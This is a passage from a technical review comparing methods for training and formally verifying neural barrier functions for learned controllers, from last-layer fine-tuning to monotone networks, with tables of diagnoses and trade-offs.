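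For the quadrotor, they report the same sets for both verifiers. Without fine-tuning, changing the verifier reduced the loop's successes from eight to one, a larger difference than fine-tuning made in any row. Someone with a failing run might therefore gain more from changing the verifier than from improving the repair step.

Chen and colleagues write that fine-tuning consistently improved both the success rate and the average running time on the quadrotor. But with mixed-integer programming, both variants succeeded every time, so only the running time could improve. Averages are also hard to interpret where runs hit the time limit, because nobody knows how long they would have taken.

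More runs would settle much of this. If the true success rates on the double integrator were 5 in 8 and 3 in 8, an experiment would need about 60 seeds per variant to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The public code makes this possible. Its documentation, *Verification-Aided Learning of NN Vector Barrier Functions*, gives a command that takes the seed and the method as options, and commented files contain the experimental settings. The mixed-integer verifier relies on Gurobi, a commercial solver. At two hours per run, the 120 runs for one setting would take at most 240 hours of computing.

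### Signs of failure and what to change

A failed run usually provides evidence about which part to change. The diagnoses below follow from how the loop works, but the 2024 experiments do not test them.

| What the user sees | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The loss stays high even on the training samples | Too small a network, too few components, or an unsafe system | Simulate first, then enlarge φ or add components |
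| The initial and unsafe samples alone give contradictory inequalities | φ cannot separate the two sets | φ |
| The inequalities conflict only once the step condition is included | A does not suit φ | Retrain A, usually together with φ |
| Fine-tuning runs for many rounds without an answer | A very thin or empty target set | Stop the search and retrain φ and A |
| Step-condition violations lie far from every simulated trajectory | A workspace larger than the safety claim needs | The workspace |
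| The verifier runs out of time with neither a proof nor a counterexample | Too many undecided ReLUs | The verifier, or a smaller φ |

The second and third rows need one extra calculation. The initial and unsafe conditions do not involve A, so a user can drop the step inequalities and check whether any last layer satisfies the remaining inequalities. If none does, that φ will not work with any choice of A.

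Shrinking the workspace is the easiest change to make and the easiest to misuse, because it also weakens the safety claim.

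## Choosing among methods for certifying learned controllers

Last-layer fine-tuning suits a user who needs a proof for a finished controller on a small system. Whether another method would suit better depends on whether the controller can still change, whether test results would do instead of a proof, how large the system is, and whether the search must be guaranteed to end. These choices affect each other. For example, leaving the control input free makes a safe design easier to find but removes the convexity that the termination guarantee relies on.

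### Designing for safety without a proof

Fazlyab's 2024 work with Manda and Chen applies when the control input is still free to choose. The method trains a neural network as a control barrier function h, which a safety filter uses to determine which inputs keep the system safe. The states with h ≥ 0 form the learned safe set. The method aims to make this set as large as possible, because a small set makes the filter restrictive.

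The set defined by h cannot include every allowed state. Suppose a car approaches a wall at speed 2 and can brake at a rate of at most 1. It needs a distance of 2²/2 = 2 to stop. If it is only 1 away from the wall, it has not hit anything yet, but no input can prevent the crash. A good h excludes states like this and as few others as possible.

Manda and colleagues first combine all the safety constraints into one function, using a minimum for "and" and a maximum for "or". They then replace each minimum and maximum with a smooth lower bound, which gives a function c that is nonnegative only at allowed states. They define the barrier function as h = c − δ, where δ is a network whose output cannot be negative. The learned safe set, where h ≥ 0, therefore contains no forbidden state, whatever the network's weights. Training still has to ensure that some input can always keep the system inside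 the set.

For that they use a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which characterizes the largest set that some choice of inputs can keep safe:

min{c(x) − h(x), maxᵤ ḣ(x, u) + γh(x)} = 0.

Here ḣ(x, u) is the rate of change of h under input u, and γ is a positive constant, unrelated to the γ in the step condition. The second term is negative where even the best input violates the control barrier condition. If both terms are positive, h is lower than it needs to be. The Hamilton-Jacobi loss averages the square of the left-hand side over sampled states, so it penalizes unnecessary caution as well as danger. A second loss penalizes only violations of the safety condition.

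Manda and colleagues tested this on an aircraft model with seven states and three limited inputs. They trained on a million states and evaluated the result on ten million random ones.

| Training method | Mean violation | Share of allowed volume kept |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi loss alone | 0.088 | 70.7% |
| Both losses, with improved sampling | 0.081 | 70.0% |
| Safety condition alone | 0.0003 | 0.0008% |
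| Earlier method using counterexamples | 0.240 | 57.9% |
| DeepReach, an earlier Hamilton-Jacobi method | 0.500 | 95.1% |

Training the barrier function h on the safety condition alone made h negative almost everywhere. Such a function satisfies the condition if some input can always raise h fast enough, but its safe set is almost empty. Most of the improvement came from the Hamilton-Jacobi loss, since adding the second loss and better sampling changed little.

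The 70% is a share of the smoothed allowed set, which can include doomed states, so the best achievable share may be well below 100%. On a double integrator, the earlier counterexample method kept all of the allowed volume with a mean violation of 0.177, which suggests that it kept states it should have excluded. The mean violation averages the size of the shortfall, including at states outside the learned safe set, where a violation does no harm, so it is not a crash probability.

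Manda and colleagues say a key limitation of their method is that it gives no guarantees on the learned set. It also needs many samples, and each trained network applies only to one domain and obstacle layout. The method is a reasonable choice when a large safe set matters more than a proof, but a user who needs a proof must still verify h.

### Proving that a safe input always exists

*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for verifying these functions in continuous time. A trajectory can leave the safe set only by crossing its boundary, where the barrier function b is zero. The method therefore divides the state space into a grid and discards cells that cannot contain the boundary. In the remaining cells, it lists the possible on-off patterns of the neurons. The network is linear within each pattern, and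 a solver looks for boundary states where no admissible input keeps b from falling.

It must also check the corners where linear pieces meet. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with b = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| and a system in which x₁ changes at rate x₁ + u and x₂ at rate −x₁ + 5x₂. Near the state (0, 1), the input u that keeps b from falling must be about −5 or less just to the right and about 5 or more just to the left. Each piece passes on its own, but no single input works at the corner, where x₂ grows whatever the input.

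Checking a network without assuming a particular controller can avoid false alarms. In an obstacle-avoidance problem, one network failed a check that assumed a particular controller, because that controller made b fall at a rate of 1.30 at a state where b would have risen with zero input. The same network passed the exact check, which doesn't assume a controller. A user whose controller fails certification might therefore add a filter and certify the filtered system, if changing the controller's outputs is acceptable.

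Computation time rises quickly with the number of state variables. A two-dimensional problem took 620 seconds using a network with two layers of 512 neurons. A six-dimensional spacecraft problem took 13,906 seconds, even though its network had three layers of only 32 neurons, because the method had to examine 207,405 activation patterns.

*SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reduced this computation by training networks with fewer linear pieces along the boundary. Its training loss encourages nearby boundary states to share the same on-off pattern of neurons. On the spacecraft problem, with four layers of eight neurons, this cut the number of boundary pieces by about 90%, to 627, without reducing the share of the safe region that the network covered. In one obstacle-avoidance case, however, coverage fell by about 6%.

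The verifier in SEEV also avoids the grid. It finds one boundary piece on a line between a safe and an unsafe state, then reaches the neighbouring pieces by switching one neuron at a time. It tries simple sufficient conditions before the exact ones. It took 22.4 seconds on an eight-dimensional problem, while the 2023 method and two general-purpose solvers each ran for more than three hours without finishing. Both exact methods apply only to ReLU networks, and higher-dimensional systems remain difficult.

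### Checking larger and smoother networks

*Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, 2020) uses a satisfiability-modulo-theories (SMT) solver as the verifier in a train-then-verify loop for systems with no free input. The solver determines whether any state satisfies a formula, written in logic and arithmetic, that describes a violation of the barrier conditions.

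SMT solvers can handle a wide range of formulas, but their running time can jump suddenly. In the 2023 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the solver dReal checked a two-dimensional problem with 20 neurons in 0.36 seconds and one with 32 neurons in 1.27 seconds. With 64 neurons, it ran for over three hours without returning an answer, while the exact ReLU method took about two seconds.

The more recent *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) replaces exact formulas with linear bounds on the network, its gradient and the dynamics over small regions of the state space. The continuous-time condition multiplies the gradient by the dynamics, so the method also needs linear bounds on products. For example, pq ≥ p + q − 1 for any p and q between 0 and 1. At p = q = ½, this bound gives 0, although the product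 is ¼. If the bounds are too loose to settle a region, the method splits the region in two and tries again.

In one test, this took 1.66 seconds, while dReal took 635 seconds. It also verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in 145 seconds, while dReal timed out. These networks used tanh, a smooth activation that the exact ReLU methods cannot handle. The running time depended heavily on the problem. The network verified in 1.66 seconds had two layers of 64 neurons, but another with the same layers needed 2,147 seconds and about three million regions.

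The method checks a finished candidate but doesn't train one. Because it can return counterexamples, it could replace the SMT solver in a training loop.

α,β-CROWN, the second verifier in the 2024 fine-tuning experiments, now supports similar checks. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to express control barrier conditions in a form it accepts. If the admissible inputs form a polytope and the dynamics are linear in the input, the best input is always at one of the polytope's corners, so the verifier only has to compare finitely many inputs. The same interface handles barrier functions for fixed controllers. The tutorial gives no running times for barrier checks.

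### Training networks that are easy to verify

Li and colleagues point out that training on counterexamples typically needs a specially designed starting network and may produce a network that is hard to verify. They recommend certified training, which uses the verifier's bounds in the loss. The method divides the state space into boxes, computes a guaranteed lower bound on the safety margin in each box, and adjusts the weights to raise any negative bound. If a bound stays negative, the method splits the box. In a 2D quadrotor environment, a network trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples, although they don't give this figure specifically for barrier functions.

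An earlier paper, *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2024), used this kind of region-splitting verification in training control barrier functions. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) removes the separate verification step. In its experiments, the network size a problem required depended more on the dynamics than on the number of states.

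Last-layer fine-tuning cannot make a network easier to verify in this way. All the barrier network's ReLUs lie in the frozen layers, so the same neurons stay undecided in every round. A user could apply certified training to the whole network, then fine-tune its last layer if the final check fails. The 2024 paper does not test this combination.

### Scaling to thousands of states

The largest systems here have far more states than the quadrotor's six, but they also have a special structure. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) consider systems in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any state variable at the next step. In their traffic model, for example, adding cars to one road segment never reduces the number on any segment at the next step. Raising any variable of an unsafe state must also leave it unsafe, which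 is true if "unsafe" means that at least one segment is too crowded.

Alavi and colleagues prove that such a system is safe exactly when it has a barrier function B that is itself monotone, meaning that B never decreases when a state variable rises. They train a network that is monotone by design, so they can check a whole box of states using only its lowest and highest corners. For example, suppose that whenever B is at most δ, it must stay at most δ after one step. If B > δ at the lowest corner, the same is true throughout the box, and the requirement doesn't apply there. Otherwise, it is enough to check that the highest corner moves to a state with B ≤ δ, because every other state in the box moves to one where B is no higher. A training loss of zero at the corners proves the certificate for the whole space. The method needs only a simulator, not the system's equations.

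The monotone method certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 states in 787 seconds, using 13,666 simulator queries. On a population model, it took about ten seconds in 100 dimensions, while a counterexample-guided method with an SMT solver succeeded in two dimensions but did not converge within 12 hours in three. Running time depends on more than the number of states, since a 1,000-state model of ribosomes took 14,113 seconds, about 18 times as long as the oscillator network.

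The structural assumptions rule out many robots. The double integrator in the 2024 paper does not qualify because its unsafe set is a small rectangle with allowed states above it. A controller that brakes harder as a vehicle moves further forward also breaks monotonicity, because a larger position leads to a smaller next velocity. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the traffic and oscillator models they test are monotone to begin with. They also show that the number of queries grows only linearly with the number of states, but they assume that the number of boxes does not grow. An ordinary grid would violate this assumption, since splitting each variable's range in half gives 2ⁿ boxes for n states.

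### When the search must end

Last-layer fine-tuning is guaranteed to find a certificate if the set of valid last-layer weights contains a small ball, whereas a time limit only ensures that a search stops. The guarantee of finding a certificate relies on each state imposing linear constraints on the last-layer weights.

This argument fails for control barrier functions because the valid weights need not form a convex set, even if only the last layer can change. Suppose x₁ changes at rate u, with u between −1 and 1, and x₂ always falls at rate 1. At a boundary state where h has slopes w₁ and w₂, the condition is |w₁| − w₂ ≥ 0. The slopes (1, 1) satisfy it with u = 1, and (−1, 1) satisfy it with u = −1, but their average, (0, 1), fails because it gives −1. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan's search avoids the same difficulty for control Lyapunov functions by using an existing controller.

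For most users, the verifier's speed probably matters more than the guarantee. Even with fine-tuning, 9 of the 32 runs in the 2024 experiments reached the two-hour limit without a certificate. The guarantee matters most when the controller is fixed, each check is fast, and ordinary retraining keeps failing.

| Method | Controller | Proof | Scale shown in experiments | Does the search end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
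| Last-layer fine-tuning (Chen and colleagues) | Fixed | Yes | 6 states | Yes, with a certificate, if the valid weights contain a ball |
| Hamilton-Jacobi loss (Manda and colleagues) | Free, with a filter | No | 7 states | Training ends without a certificate |
| Exact checking with regularized training (SEEV) | Free, with a filter | Yes, for ReLU networks | 8 states | No guarantee for retraining |
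| Linear bound propagation (Vertovec and colleagues) | Fixed or free | Yes | 512 neurons | Checks one candidate and may be inconclusive |
| Certified training (Li and colleagues) | Fixed or free | Yes, if the final check succeeds | 2D quadrotor, not specific to barrier functions | No guarantee |
| Monotone networks (Alavi and colleagues) | Fixed or free, if the system is monotone | Yes | 13,659 states | Stops at a preset limit, possibly without a certificate |
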